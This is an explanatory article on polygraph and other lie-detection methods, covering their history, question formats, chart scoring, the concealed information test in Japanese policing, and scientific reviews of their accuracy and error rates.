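# Lie-detection technology and how institutions have used it

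## What lie detectors measure and where they came from

A lie detector is an instrument or procedure that infers deception from signs such as sweat, pulse, breathing, blood flow in the brain, the sound of the voice or eye movement, rather than from the words a person speaks. Deception means saying what one believes to be false in order to mislead, so a sincere mistake does not count. The best-known device is the polygraph, which records breathing, blood pressure or pulse, and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) while a person answers yes-or-no questions. American police use it on suspects and recruits, and American security agencies use it on applicants and on staff who handle secrets. Israel, Japan and Canada also use it, but it is much rarer in Europe.

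*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is the most thorough account of the reasoning behind lie detectors. The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, wrote it for the Department of Energy, which was then giving polygraph tests to staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories.

### From the lie to the verdict

Users of any lie detector rely on the same chain of steps. Lying puts a person in some mental state, such as fear of being caught, which changes something in the body or brain. A sensor records the change, and an examiner or a computer program turns the record into a verdict. In a polygraph test about a bank robbery, for example, the robber denies the crime, worries that the denial will fail, and sweats a little more. Electrodes on two fingers pick up the rise in skin conductance, and the examiner marks the answer as deceptive because the rise is bigger than on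 the other questions. Polygraph practitioners accept that the instrument does not measure deception itself. According to the National Research Council, they claim that bodily responses are stronger when people deceive than when they do not.

Lies cause signals, but the examiner starts with a signal and reasons back to a lie, and the two directions have different probabilities. A researcher who tells volunteers to lie, and counts how many react strongly, is estimating the probability of a reaction given a lie. The examiner needs the probability of a lie given a reaction. Bayes' theorem connects them:

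P(lie given reaction) = P(reaction given lie) × P(lie) ÷ P(reaction)

Truthful people can also react to a question, for reasons other than lying. If many of them do, a reaction is weak evidence of lying even when nearly every liar reacts. Lawyers use the term "prosecutor's fallacy" for confusing the probability that a liar reacts with the probability that someone who reacts is lying. The National Research Council pointed out that this mistake is easy to make with most polygraph research, because the researchers decide who will lie and then measure their physical reactions.

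No one has found a reaction that occurs only when people lie. The signals a polygraph records also occur without lying, as an old experiment with playing cards shows. A volunteer picks a card, and the experimenter asks about each card in turn. Volunteers who deny picking any of them lie only about the chosen card, and they react differently to it. But Kugelmass, Lieblich and Bergman reported in 1967 that volunteers who claimed to have picked every card also reacted differently to the chosen card, although it was the only one they told the truth about. The volunteers reacted to the card because it meant something to them, whether or not they were lying about it.

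Many things besides lying change the signals a polygraph records. So many stimuli raise skin conductance that a rise alone hardly identifies its cause, and some patients' blood pressure rises merely because a doctor is measuring it. In laboratory studies of social stigma, members of stigmatised groups showed a cardiovascular pattern of threat while working on difficult tasks, and so did the people interacting with them. These volunteers sat in recording rooms wearing blood-pressure cuffs, much like job applicants taking a polygraph test, but nobody had asked them to lie. Heart rate and skin conductance can also move in opposite directions in the same person during the same task.

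Taken literally, Kleinmuntz and Szucko's *On the Fallibility of Lie Detection* overstates the objection when it claims that lying produces no measurable physiological response and that "lie detection" is therefore meaningless. Several experimenters in the 1910s and 1920s found raised blood pressure in people who were deceiving them. It is safer to say that lying often produces a response, but that other things produce the same one.

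Researchers also disagree about which mental state causes the reactions that lie detectors record. William Marston, the American psychologist who devised the first blood-pressure test, thought it was fear. Others proposed a conflict between the habit of answering honestly and the wish to deny, an emotion people learned in childhood to associate with lying, or the threat of punishment. Another candidate is the orienting response, the small alerting reaction people have to anything new or personally significant, such as hearing their own name across a noisy room. Under most of these theories, an innocent person can react too. Someone who once lost a job over a false accusation of theft may dread being asked "Did you take the money?" and have a racing pulse even when answering truthfully.

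Lie-detector signals could still be useful, provided somebody has measured how often liars and truthful people react. Doctors have similarly long used eye pressure to look for glaucoma, although the readings of healthy and diseased eyes overlap a good deal. But without a well-supported account of the mechanism, nobody can be confident that the measured rates apply to people who haven't been studied. Spies and terrorists do not volunteer for controlled trials, so anyone who applies laboratory error rates to them is extrapolating.

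### Falsehood, belief and fear

Discussions of lie detectors often confuse three questions: whether a statement is false, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker is afraid. Answering one does not answer the others. An eyewitness who confidently identifies the wrong man says something false but believes it, and may feel calm. A practised swindler may be just as calm while saying things he doesn't believe. An innocent suspect facing prison may be terrified while telling the truth.

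Among a swindler, a frightened innocent suspect and a mistaken eyewitness, only the swindler is lying. A polygraph comes closest to measuring fear, or arousal more broadly, so it would single out the innocent suspect. Even a flawless lie detector would pass the eyewitness, because it would test whether the witness believes the account, not whether the account is true, so investigators would still need other evidence to establish what happened.

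A question can frighten even someone who answers it truthfully. The National Research Council gave the example of a weapons scientist whom an examiner asks, "Have you committed espionage?" An innocent scientist might well react more to that than to a question about ever having taken something that belonged to someone else. Whether people believe they are lying also depends on how they understand the question. Suppose two employees each once carried a badly wrapped classified report out of a secure area for a minute, and an examiner asks whether they have ever given secrets to an unauthorised person. Both give the same answer, but their charts differ because one remembers the report with a jolt and the other never thinks of it.

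### Counting the errors

To measure a lie detector's accuracy, researchers need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether each person was lying. In a laboratory, they can create it by having some volunteers commit a mock theft and then deny it. Outside the laboratory it is often missing, and sometimes nobody has settled what would count as the truth. Energy Department officials told the National Research Council's committee that, among the first 2,000 employees in the screening programme, 85 had charts showing a significant reaction but were cleared by examiners after admitting minor security lapses. These were false alarms if the programme was looking for spies, but successes if it was looking for any breach of the rules, in which case an unknown number of colleagues with similar lapses had gone undetected. According to the National Research Council, the examiners seemed to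 move between these two definitions of what they were looking for.

Three numbers describe how a test performs when it is known who was lying. Sensitivity is the share of liars the test flags as deceptive. The false positive rate is the share of truthful people it flags, and specificity is one minus that rate. The base rate is the share of the people tested who are lying, so it describes the group rather than the test.

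One of the Council's illustrations implies a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 16 per cent. If police give such a test to 100 suspects, 50 of whom are lying, it flags 40 liars and 8 truthful people, so five out of six flagged suspects are liars. If an employer gives the same test to 1,000 staff, 50 of whom are lying, it again flags 40 liars but also flags 152 of the 950 truthful employees, so only about one in five flagged employees is a liar. In general, a flag multiplies the odds of lying by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which here is 80 ÷ 16, or five. The odds therefore rise from 1:1 to 5:1 for the suspects and from 1:19 to 5:19 for the staff.

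A specific-incident test concerns one known event, such as a theft, and is usually given to people already implicated by other evidence. A screening test asks many people about possible wrongdoing when no particular event is known. Liars are usually much rarer among people being screened, and the examiner has to ask vague questions, such as "Have you had any unreported contacts with a foreign government representative?" Screening job applicants also relies on the assumption that someone who hides past drug use, for example, is more likely to leak secrets later. The National Research Council found no stated theory in the polygraph literature to support that assumption, and no evidence for it.

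Sensitivity and the false positive rate also depend on a choice. A polygraph chart yields a score, and somebody decides how high the score must be before it counts as deception. Researchers therefore use the accuracy index to describe a test apart from any cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen liar scores as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfection; across 52 sets of laboratory polygraph data the National Research Council found a median of 0.86. Even a test with an index of 0.8 leaves a wide range of policies open:

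| Cut-off | Liars flagged | Truthful people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 12% |
| Balanced | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| Suspicious | 88% | 50% |

An agency that claims to catch 88 per cent of liars may be using the same test as one that catches half of them, but with a cutoff that also leads it to accuse half of its honest staff.

### Marston, Larson and Keeler

The idea of detecting lies from the body predates the work of the three Americans who usually get the credit. The Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso was speculating about it in the mid-1890s, according to Invention & Technology's *The Truth About The Lie Detector*. In 1914 the psychologist Vittorio Benussi reported that lying changed the ratio between breathing in and breathing out, which he attributed to "internal excitement".

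Marston began work on blood pressure in 1915, as a graduate student in Hugo Münsterberg's psychology laboratory at Harvard. His son later credited the idea to Marston's wife Elizabeth, who had noticed that her blood pressure seemed to climb when she was angry or excited. Her observation had nothing to do with lying, but in *Systolic Blood Pressure Symptoms of Deception* (1917), Marston described his subject as the changes in blood pressure that result from "an effort to hide the truth".

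That autumn, with the United States at war, he offered the test as a way to detect espionage to a psychology committee of the National Research Council, which would review the polygraph more than eighty years later. John Shepard, who chaired the subcommittee on the proposal, raised what is still the main scientific objection to lie detection. He wrote that skin and blood-vessel reactions might be more delicate indicators than blood pressure, "but the same results would be caused by ..." that judging an individual case would be practically impossible.

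Marston was undeterred and later claimed correct results in 97 of 100 criminal cases in Boston, a figure based on his own account. He offered his test to the defence in *Frye v. United States*, where a federal appeals court upheld its exclusion in 1923. *Frye's Backstory*, a history of the case, records that he disliked people saying he had invented the test. He preferred "discovered", which implies that the link between lying and blood pressure is a fact of nature. Marston later created the comic-book heroine Wonder Woman, whose magic lasso forces anyone it encircles to tell the truth.

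The instrument came out of a police department. August Vollmer, the reforming police chief of Berkeley, California, hoped that science would make interrogation more accurate and humane, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In 1920 John Larson joined his force with a new doctorate in physiology, becoming the first rookie officer in the country with a doctorate. Marston had measured blood pressure at intervals, which could miss a brief reaction. Larson's 1921 apparatus recorded blood pressure continuously, along with breathing. Larson acknowledged his debt to Marston in the title of his paper, *Modification of the Marston Deception Test* (1922).

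Larson's first case, in April 1921, was a run of thefts at a women's residence hall at the University of California, and by one account he questioned all ninety residents. At the error rates in the example above, testing ninety women to find one thief would also flag about fourteen innocent women. That summer a San Francisco paper printed the chart of a murder suspect, William Hightower, across its page with an arrow at each presumed lie, and the press soon settled on the name "lie detector". Larson continued to publish in scientific journals and to say that the results were doubtful as court evidence. In 1965, the year he died, he wrote that his invention had become a Frankenstein's monster, which he had spent more than forty years fighting.

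Leonarde Keeler, who had helped Larson as a schoolboy, built a compact, portable version of the machine, patented it, and controlled who could buy one. He sold his services to businesses and government, sought to appear in court as the expert on his own instrument, and opened the first school for polygraph examiners. He and Larson disagreed about what the device was for. Larson worked to standardise the interview so that results would depend less on who was asking. Keeler stressed the polygraph's use in interrogation, wanted examiners to have more discretion, and did not put the method through systematic peer review. Keeler's approach had the commercial advantage, but it left a problem that researchers still face, because it is hard to tell whether an examination succeeded because of the chart or the questioner.

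### Body, brain, voice, eyes and face

Later inventors mostly changed the sensor and kept the same reasoning. The polygraph is still the leading technique for measuring the body's responses, with a cuff on the upper arm, electrodes on the fingers or palm, and bands around the chest and abdomen. The two main brain techniques are functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity, and scalp electrodes, which record the brain's electrical response to a word or picture. Voice analysers search speech for tremors or shifts in pitch that their makers attribute to stress. Cameras can follow the pupils, the gaze and brief movements of the face, which some developers treat as signs of concealed emotion or mental effort.

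Brain measurements bypass sweat and pulse, but they still rely on the assumption that lying produces a particular mental state. In 2003, the National Research Council judged that most of the alternatives to the polygraph then under development, including brain measures, shared its theoretical limits, because their users still assumed that a person with something to hide would respond differently from a person without. More precise equipment does not solve this problem. An honest witness who struggles to remember a date is also making a mental effort, and a scanner that measured effort perfectly would detect hers too.

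## How a polygraph examination reaches a verdict

A polygraph examination usually takes one to three hours, but each run through the questions lasts only a few minutes, partly because the blood-pressure cuff becomes uncomfortable after ten or twelve. Examiners spend most of the remaining time talking with the subject, and they treat this as part of the test. No bodily reaction occurs only when people lie, so an examiner learns little from a suspect's reaction to "Did you take the money?" on its own. The examiner has to compare it with the reaction to something else, and much of the procedure is meant to make that comparison informative.

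### The interview and the demonstration

According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), a review for the American Congress, the interview before the test takes 20 to 90 minutes. In a criminal case, the examiner explains the suspect's legal rights, gets consent, and asks about illnesses and drugs that might affect the recordings, usually without taking a blood sample to check the answers. The two then discuss the suspect's background and the alleged offence, and go over the test questions.

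Examiners also try to persuade suspects during the interview that any lie will be obvious, in the belief that this calms honest people and worries liars. Some collect evidence at this stage. Those who follow the method of John Reid, the founder of a private polygraph school, look for "behavioral symptoms" of lying, such as evasive answers or complaints that a physical disability will spoil the recording. They weigh these together with the charts, although an innocent person with a heart condition has good reason to make the same complaint.

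Many examiners also give a short demonstration. The Department of Defense Polygraph Institute (DoDPI), which trained federal examiners, taught a version in which the person writes down a number, such as 7, and the examiner asks whether it was 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9. The person answers no every time, and the examiner expects the largest reaction at 7. According to DoDPI's *Federal Examiner Handbook* (2006), the main purpose is to assure people that the procedure works on them. Some examiners outside the federal government have used secretly marked cards to be sure of the right answer.

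The demonstration is weaker evidence that the polygraph can detect lies than it seems. The federal examiner already knows the number, and so knows where to look on the chart. The person may also react to the number because they chose it, as with the chosen card in the 1967 experiment, and not because they are lying. The demonstration may still help, because its effect depends on the impression it leaves. Some research that the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed suggested that such demonstrations make the later test more accurate.

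### Four ways of asking about a theft

Suppose $750 has disappeared from Jones's office and police suspect a clerk. Examiners have four main formats for questioning the clerk.

| Format | Question about the theft | What the examiner compares it with | Expected of an innocent clerk | Expected of the thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant-irrelevant | "Did you take $750 from Jones' office?" | "Is today Tuesday?" | Reacts about equally to both | Reacts more to the theft question |
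| Comparison question | The same | "Before age 18, did you ever take anything of value?" | Reacts more to the comparison question | Reacts more to the theft question |
| Directed lie | The same | "Did you ever commit a minor traffic violation?", which he must answer falsely | Reacts more to the directed lie | Reacts more to the theft question |
| Concealed information | "Where did the thief hide the money?", followed by the true hiding place | Four false hiding places | Shows no consistent preference | Reacts most to the true hiding place |

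The weakness of the relevant-irrelevant format, the oldest, is that anyone can tell which questions matter, so an innocent clerk may well react more to a question about theft than to one about the day of the week. The Office of Technology Assessment found that by 1983 examiners rarely used the format to investigate a particular crime, but most screening of job applicants relied on an adaptation of it. In screening, the examiner also compares reactions across the questions about wrongdoing, assuming that an applicant will lie about only a few.

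Examiners devised the comparison question format to give innocent people something to worry about other than the crime. They add questions about past misdeeds that resemble the crime and that most people have committed in some form. Suppose the examiner asks the clerk whether he has ever stolen anything, and he admits to taking pencils home from work. The examiner dismisses this as unimportant and rewords the question: "Other than what we have discussed, did you ever steal anything in your life?" If the clerk starts to confess more, the examiner steers him away, because the comparison requires him to doubt his answer. Eventually he answers no, though he suspects that this is not quite true.

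The examiner doesn't explain the real purpose of these questions, and tells the clerk that they will show whether he is the type of person who would steal. The clerk believes that the examiner wants the truth, but the examiner wants him to lie, or at least to doubt his answer. David Raskin, a University of Utah psychologist who did much of the research on the format, described comparison questions as "intentionally vague and extremely difficult to answer truthfully with an unqualified 'No'". Federal examiners limit them to an earlier period of the person's life so that they don't cover the crime under investigation.

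In the directed-lie version, the examiner gets the clerk to admit some minor offence and then tells him to deny it during the test. The examiner no longer has to manoeuvre him into lying, and knows for certain that the answer is false. But the clerk knows that this lie is harmless and that the examiner asked for it, so it is harder to see why the lie should trouble him more than an accusation of theft.

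In the federal version of the comparison question test for a theft, the examiner asks ten questions, 20 to 25 seconds apart. Three concern the theft and three are comparison questions. The others include a neutral opening question, which absorbs the reaction people have to the start of any test, and questions such as "Is there something else you are afraid I will ask you a question about?", which are meant to uncover other worries. The examiner usually asks the whole list three times, producing three charts.

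### Scoring the charts

Examiners in Keeler's tradition judged a chart as a whole. Cleve Backster, an American examiner, later developed a numerical scoring method, and federal agencies adopted a variation of it. On the seven-position scale, the scorer compares the reaction to each theft question with the reaction to a nearby comparison question, and gives each channel (breathing, skin conductance and blood pressure) a score from -3 to +3. A positive score means the comparison question produced the stronger reaction, which counts towards truthfulness.

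*The Utah Numerical Scoring System* (Bell, Raskin and colleagues, 1999) gives rules for choosing the score. For skin conductance, the score is 1 if one reaction is twice as large as the other, 2 if it is three times as large, and 3 if it is four times as large, provided that the tracing is stable and the reaction is the largest on the chart. For blood pressure, a rise one and a half times as large is enough for a 1. For breathing, the scorer looks mainly for shallower breaths or a brief pause.

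Suppose that on the first chart the clerk's skin-conductance line rises 12 millimetres at the comparison question and 5 at "Did you take any of that money?" The ratio is 2.4, so the score is +1. His blood-pressure line rises 9 millimetres and 5 millimetres, a ratio of 1.8, for another +1. His breathing is the same at both questions, for a score of 0. The first theft question therefore scores +2 on the first chart. The scorer repeats this for every theft question on every chart:

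| Theft question | Chart 1 | Chart 2 | Chart 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did you take any of that money? | +2 | +1 | 0 | +3 |
| Did you take any of that money from Jones's office? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Do you know where any of that money is now? | 0 | -1 | 0 | -1 |
| Total | +3 | 0 | +1 | +4 |

Under the DoDPI rules, the clerk passes only if every question sums to at least +1 and the total is at least +6. He fails if any question sums to -3 or lower or the total is -6 or lower. Any other result is "no opinion", which is what he gets here. The examiner may then run a fourth and a fifth chart, but no more, using the same cut-offs.

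If the fourth chart adds +1, 0 and +2, the sums become +4, +2 and +1, the total is +7, and the clerk passes. If it adds 0, 0 and -2 instead, the third question falls to -3 and he fails, although his total is still +2. The federal rules make it easier to fail than to pass, because a low enough score on one question is enough to fail. Bell and colleagues used only the total, with cut-offs of +6 and -6, for tests in which a suspect must be lying on all the theft questions or on none. On such a test they would call a total of +2 inconclusive.

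Most scores are zero. When Raskin scored the charts of 50 laboratory volunteers, more than 70 per cent of his scores for breathing were zero, compared with about half for skin conductance and blood pressure. A verdict therefore depends mostly on sweat and blood pressure. When two trained scorers both reach a definite verdict, they agree in more than 95 per cent of cases. They would also agree about the chart of an innocent person who was frightened, so their agreement doesn't show that the verdict is correct.

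Accuracy rates also depend on how researchers count inconclusive results. In one of the Utah group's experiments, examiners correctly identified 53 per cent of the guilty volunteers, wrongly cleared 20 per cent and reached no verdict on the other 27 per cent. By leaving out the inconclusive cases, the researchers could report that 73 per cent of their decisions about guilty volunteers were correct.

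### The fear of a false accusation

The comparison question test works only if an innocent person reacts more to a vague question about old misdeeds than to the accusation itself. In *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (2012), the psychologist Gershon Ben-Shakhar argued that in a real police investigation, the question of whether they did it highly arouses both honest and deceptive suspects, so they may react alike. The clerk could lose his job and go to prison over the $750, but nobody will prosecute him for the pencils. If he reacts more strongly to the theft question for that reason, the scorer will count the reaction as a sign of guilt.

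Defenders of the test reply that people worry most about the answer they expect to be caught on. An innocent clerk knows that his answer to the theft question is true, however threatening the question is. He knows or suspects that his answer to the comparison question is false, and the examiner has told him that it bears on what type of person he is. If he trusts the instrument, he should expect it to clear him of the theft and expose him on the comparison question. Defenders can also point to laboratory experiments, including those that Bell and colleagues summarised, in which 89 per cent of the verdicts on innocent volunteers were correct, excluding inconclusive cases.

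This reply is coherent, but it depends on the clerk trusting the test. An innocent man who has heard that polygraphs make mistakes has good reason to dread the theft question, and the interview may not change his mind. Laboratory studies can't settle the matter, because their volunteers stand to lose a cash bonus at most. Polygraph examiners seem to accept that fear matters. The National Research Council noted a widespread belief, which it found plausible, that suspects are more relaxed with an examiner their own lawyer has hired, and presumably less likely to fail. Better scoring software would not remove the difficulty, since it can only score reactions that the examiner's handling of the suspect has helped to produce.

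### Testing for recognition

In 1959 the American psychologist David Lykken published the concealed information test, also known as the guilty knowledge test. The examiner looks for signs that suspects recognise details of the crime, without asking whether they committed it. Keeler had used a forerunner, in which the examiner asked about possibilities, such as the colours of a stolen car, in an order the suspect knew, and watched for tension to peak at the true one. Lykken used multiple-choice questions on several details. For example, the examiner might ask where the thief hid the loot and then offer the men's room, the coat rack, the office, the windowsill and the locker.

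Most researchers explain the test by the orienting response, the body's reaction to something that draws attention. The true detail is significant only to someone who recognises it, and that person usually sweats more, breathes less deeply and has a slower heartbeat. The slower heartbeat fits attention better than fear. A frightened innocent clerk may react strongly to all five hiding places, but he has no reason to react most to the right one, so his fear does not make him look guilty.

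An examiner can calculate in advance the risk that an innocent person will appear guilty. Suppose there are six questions, each with five equally plausible options, and the clerk knows nothing about the crime. On any one question, the right option will produce his largest reaction one time in five. The chance that it will do so on all six questions is (1/5)⁶, or one in 15,625.

If examiners required a perfect score, they would miss many thieves, because people forget details and their reactions vary. A thief who reacts most to the right option seven times in ten will do so on all six questions only 12 per cent of the time. An examiner who accepts four or more matches out of six would catch him 74 per cent of the time and would flag only 1.7 per cent of people who knew nothing.

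These figures assume that the suspect cannot guess the right answer and has not heard it. News reports, rumours and police questioning can reveal details of a crime. In two experiments that Ben-Shakhar described, innocent volunteers who knew the details were indistinguishable from guilty ones when tested straight after the mock crime. After a delay the innocent volunteers reacted less, because they had forgotten more of the details. A suspect may also know the details for other reasons, for example because they were present when someone else committed the crime. In that case the test correctly detects knowledge that is not evidence of guilt.

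The greater practical difficulty is finding enough details that the culprit will remember and nobody else knows. Ben-Shakhar cited an estimate that the test would have been usable in only 13.1 per cent of FBI polygraph cases. In two studies of real Israeli police cases, examiners had an average of about two questions per suspect. With two five-option questions, someone who knows nothing has a one in 25 chance of matching both. The test is also no use for general screening, where there is no known event to ask about.

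### Police practice in Japan

Japanese police have used the concealed information test routinely for more than half a century. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019) reported that about 100 examiners handle about 5,000 cases a year and do not use the comparison question test. The examiners train for three months. They work in police forensic laboratories and are not investigators.

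The examiner first finds out what the suspect admits to knowing about the crime and drops any question on those details. After a demonstration with playing cards, the examiner typically asks four to seven questions, each with four to six options. For a theft from a shop, the options might be a necklace, an earring, a watch, a brooch and a ring. The examiner shows the suspect the options beforehand and asks whether any of them has special meaning. A suspect who bought a watch last week might react to "watch" without knowing anything about the theft, so the examiner would replace that option or drop the question. The examiner then reads the options aloud at intervals of 20 to 30 seconds and repeats the list three to five times in different orders.

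Examiners urge investigators to request the test early to limit leaks, and they check media reports and investigation records for details the suspect may already know. Matsuda, Nittono and Allen (2012) explained in *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* that examiners judge each question separately and leave investigators to decide what the answers indicate about guilt. Judging questions separately can show what part a suspect played. A suspect who recognises the time and place of a theft, but not where the stolen item had been kept, may only have driven the thief there.

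An innocent person may react to the correct option on one question by chance but is much less likely to do so on several, and examiners lose this protection when they judge each question separately. Repeating a question reduces the effect of a passing distraction, but someone with a personal reason to notice one option may notice it every time. Laboratory research suggests that asking 12 different questions once each works much better than asking one question 12 times. Single questions also miss many people who know the answer. In 113 questions from real cases where investigators later confirmed that the suspect knew the answer, skin conductance alone detected that knowledge only 52.5 per cent of the time. Japanese examiners combine several physiological measures, which should improve on that figure.

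Japanese examiners also use the method to find out what the police don't know. If a woman is missing, for example, they may ask the suspect whether she is in city A, B, C, D or E. The police can then search first in the city that produces a different reaction. The examiner can't check such a result against a known answer, so it is a useful lead but weak proof.

Some examiners also use the test to check a suspect's story. In one Japanese case, a man who had sold a stolen ring insisted that he had found it on the road. An examiner can suggest other explanations, such as that he bought the ring, received it as a gift or stole it, and see whether he reacts more strongly to one than to the others. But an innocent man has good reason to react most to the suggestion that he stole it, so the fear of a false accusation becomes a problem again. Few researchers have studied this use of the test.

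## How accurate the polygraph is, and what happens when it screens thousands

In March 1983 President Reagan authorised federal agencies to require polygraph tests when investigating leaks of classified information. In October his administration announced that agencies could also use the test to screen staff with access to highly classified material. The House Committee on Government Operations had already asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether the evidence showed that polygraph tests worked. Reviewers have returned to that question several times since, and their accuracy estimates differ much less than their conclusions.

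### What the reviewers found

Earlier reviews of field studies had put the polygraph's average accuracy anywhere from 64 to 98 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment set minimum scientific standards and found 24 studies of the comparison question test that met them. Ten used real criminal cases and 14 used laboratory simulations, with these averages:

| Result | Real cases | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
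| Guilty people correctly identified | 86.3% | 63.7% |
| Guilty people wrongly cleared | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Innocent people correctly cleared | 76.0% | 57.9% |
| Innocent people wrongly accused | 19.1% | 14.1% |

Examiners scored much higher with real suspects than in the laboratory, mostly because the Office counted inconclusive results as failures. More than a quarter of the laboratory tests were inconclusive, compared with fewer than one in twenty of the tests on real suspects. Excluding inconclusive tests, examiners correctly judged roughly 86 per cent of the guilty and 80 per cent of the innocent in the laboratory, and 89 and 80 per cent with real suspects.

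Results also varied widely around these averages. In one set of real cases, examiners correctly cleared only 12.5 per cent of the innocent people, and in another 94.1 per cent. The Office therefore declined to give a single figure for the polygraph's accuracy. It concluded that, in investigating a particular crime, the comparison question test detects deception better than chance, but with error rates "that could be considered significant". It found almost no research on screening.

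Twenty years later the National Research Council had far more studies to choose from, but most of them were poor. Its committee found 194 and kept 57. A study qualified only if, among other things, its researchers had independent knowledge of who was lying and the people scoring the charts did not. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), only 18 per cent of the 57 scored 2 or better for the soundness of their design, and only 9 per cent did for their relevance to real polygraph use.

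The National Research Council's median accuracy index of 0.86 came from 52 sets of laboratory data, covering 3,099 examinations. Half of the datasets had an index between 0.81 and 0.91. Many of the volunteers were students or military trainees, and the typical dataset had only 48 people. Seven sets of real cases, covering 582 examinations, had a median of 0.89, not significantly different from the laboratory median. Concealed information tests had a slightly higher median than comparison question tests (0.88 versus 0.85), but the difference could be due to chance. Newer studies did not report better results than older ones.

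The committee had little success explaining why the results varied so much. Where researchers used a cut-off that flagged about 10 per cent of truthful people, examiners caught anywhere from 43 to 100 per cent of the liars, depending on the study. Small samples account for some of this variation but not all. A police force that adopts the polygraph therefore can't tell from the research whether its examiners will be near the top or bottom of that range.

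The National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident can tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", at least with people who have no training in beating them. It thought the published accuracy figures were too high for real investigations, but couldn't say by how much. It found no justification for assuming an accuracy index of 0.90 or more in practice, and many of its members thought the limit should be considerably lower.

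In 2011 the American Polygraph Association, which represents polygraph examiners, published its own assessment, *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, in which Gougler, Nelson and colleagues pooled the research. They formed a committee of the association's officers and members. From 2012 the association would require members to use techniques supported by published evidence, and the committee had to determine which ones qualified. A technique needed an average accuracy of at least 90 per cent for use as evidence and 80 per cent for investigations. In her introduction, the association's president wrote that the National Research Council's report had prompted these reforms, whose purpose was to "ensure our survival in the years ahead".

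Gougler and colleagues included 38 studies, covering 3,723 examinations. On average, 86.9 per cent of the verdicts were correct, and 12.8 per cent of the tests were inconclusive. Single-issue techniques were right 89 per cent of the time, and multiple-issue techniques 85 per cent. The researchers called the polygraph "highly accurate" but rejected claims of near-perfect accuracy. They also found too little evidence to conclude that every technique clears truthful people more often than chance would.

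The committee left two techniques out of its averages because their reported accuracy, 99.4 per cent, was so far above the rest. The developers of both techniques had run some of the studies and also taken part in them. In a small study of one technique, researchers reported perfect accuracy after removing a truthful volunteer who had falsely confessed. For the other, the committee at first received scores only for cases that the scorers had judged correctly. It advised examiners to be cautious about such results until independent researchers had confirmed them.

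The National Research Council's 0.86 and the association's 86.9 per cent measure different things, although *Testing the Limits of Evidence Based Polygraph Practices* (2016), an article in the association's journal, presents the two reviews as similar evidence. The council's figure is an accuracy index, not a percentage of correct verdicts. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and the examiner must reach a verdict on everyone with a balanced cut-off, a test with an index of 0.86 gives the correct verdict for about 78 per cent of people. The association's figure leaves out inconclusive tests, and counting those as failures lowers it to about 76 per cent.

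### When confessions decide who was lying

Researchers who study real cases need to know who was guilty, and the best evidence in a police file is often a confession. But the polygraph itself helps produce confessions. When a thief fails the test, the examiner confronts him with the result, and he may confess. If he passes, he goes home, and the police may never solve the case. Studies that rely on confessions are therefore more likely to include the charts of thieves who failed the test than of those who passed.

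The National Research Council showed how large the effect could be. Suppose 300 guilty suspects take the test and 200 fail, a true sensitivity of 67 per cent. Police press harder on those who fail, and 30 per cent of them confess, compared with 10 per cent of those who pass. That gives 60 confessions from suspects who failed and 10 from those who passed. A researcher who studies the 70 suspects who confessed will find that the polygraph caught 60 of them, and will report a sensitivity of 86 per cent.

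Studies can also miss mistakes about innocent people. If an innocent clerk fails the test, detectives may stop looking for anyone else, so the real thief never confesses and the clerk is never cleared. Researchers can't count the result as a false positive because they don't know the clerk was innocent.

Confessions could make even a worthless test look perfect. Suppose an examiner tosses a coin for each of 100 thieves, and police interrogate only the 50 it marks as liars. If 20 of them confess and no other evidence emerges, the coin will have been right in every confirmed case. William Iacono, an American psychologist and a leading critic of the comparison question test, published a thought experiment about this bias in 1991. *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019), published in the American Polygraph Association's journal, disputed it.

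The association's reviewers, Gougler and colleagues, had already acknowledged this bias, writing that confirmed cases may have correct results more often than unconfirmed ones. One study in their pool relied on confessions alone, and they noted that its near-perfect accuracy was consistent with this concern.

Laboratory researchers don't need confessions to establish who lied, because they decide who will lie, yet their median result is about the same as the one from real cases. Defenders of the polygraph can fairly cite this as evidence that confession bias doesn't explain all of its apparent success. But the two kinds of study could both overstate accuracy and still agree. Laboratory studies have other advantages over practice, since researchers test volunteers soon after a clear-cut event, with well-maintained equipment and skilled examiners. The National Research Council pointed out that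 medical tests, too, seldom perform as well in general use as in their first evaluations.

### Why the camps disagree

Examiners often say that laboratory studies understate the polygraph's accuracy, because a real thief has more to lose than a volunteer and reacts more strongly. Critics argue that innocent suspects also react to the fear of prison. If so, higher stakes could make the test better at catching liars but worse at clearing the innocent.

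The evidence doesn't settle whether the polygraph is more accurate when people have more at stake. In a 1988 analysis of 14 laboratory studies, John Kircher and colleagues found higher accuracy where volunteers had an incentive to pass. But they counted a bonus of as little as $5 as a strong incentive, and the National Research Council found no such relationship in a larger set of studies. The council found only one laboratory experiment with stakes that mattered to participants outside the polygraph room, and it was too small to be useful.

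The camps also distrust each other's sources. According to the National Research Council, agencies that rely on the polygraph had paid for most of the research. The Department of Defense Polygraph Institute sponsored studies and trained examiners, so it had an interest in finding that the test worked. The council's committee heard reports, mostly from the early 1990s, that agencies had stopped researchers from presenting results or removed them from their posts, but it did not investigate these reports. It found little difference in accuracy between studies with different funding sources, although it admitted that its classification was crude. Conflicts of interest are a reason to want independent studies, but nobody has shown that they inflated the published averages.

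The academic critics are not neutral either, since some have spent much of their careers on the rival concealed information test. One of them, Gershon Ben-Shakhar, reviewed the newer research with Iacono in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018). They wrote that supporters of the comparison question test claimed an accuracy of 90 per cent or better and cited the National Research Council's analysis in support, but misrepresented its report. They found that the quality of research had changed little in fifteen years and that the Council's main conclusions still stood.

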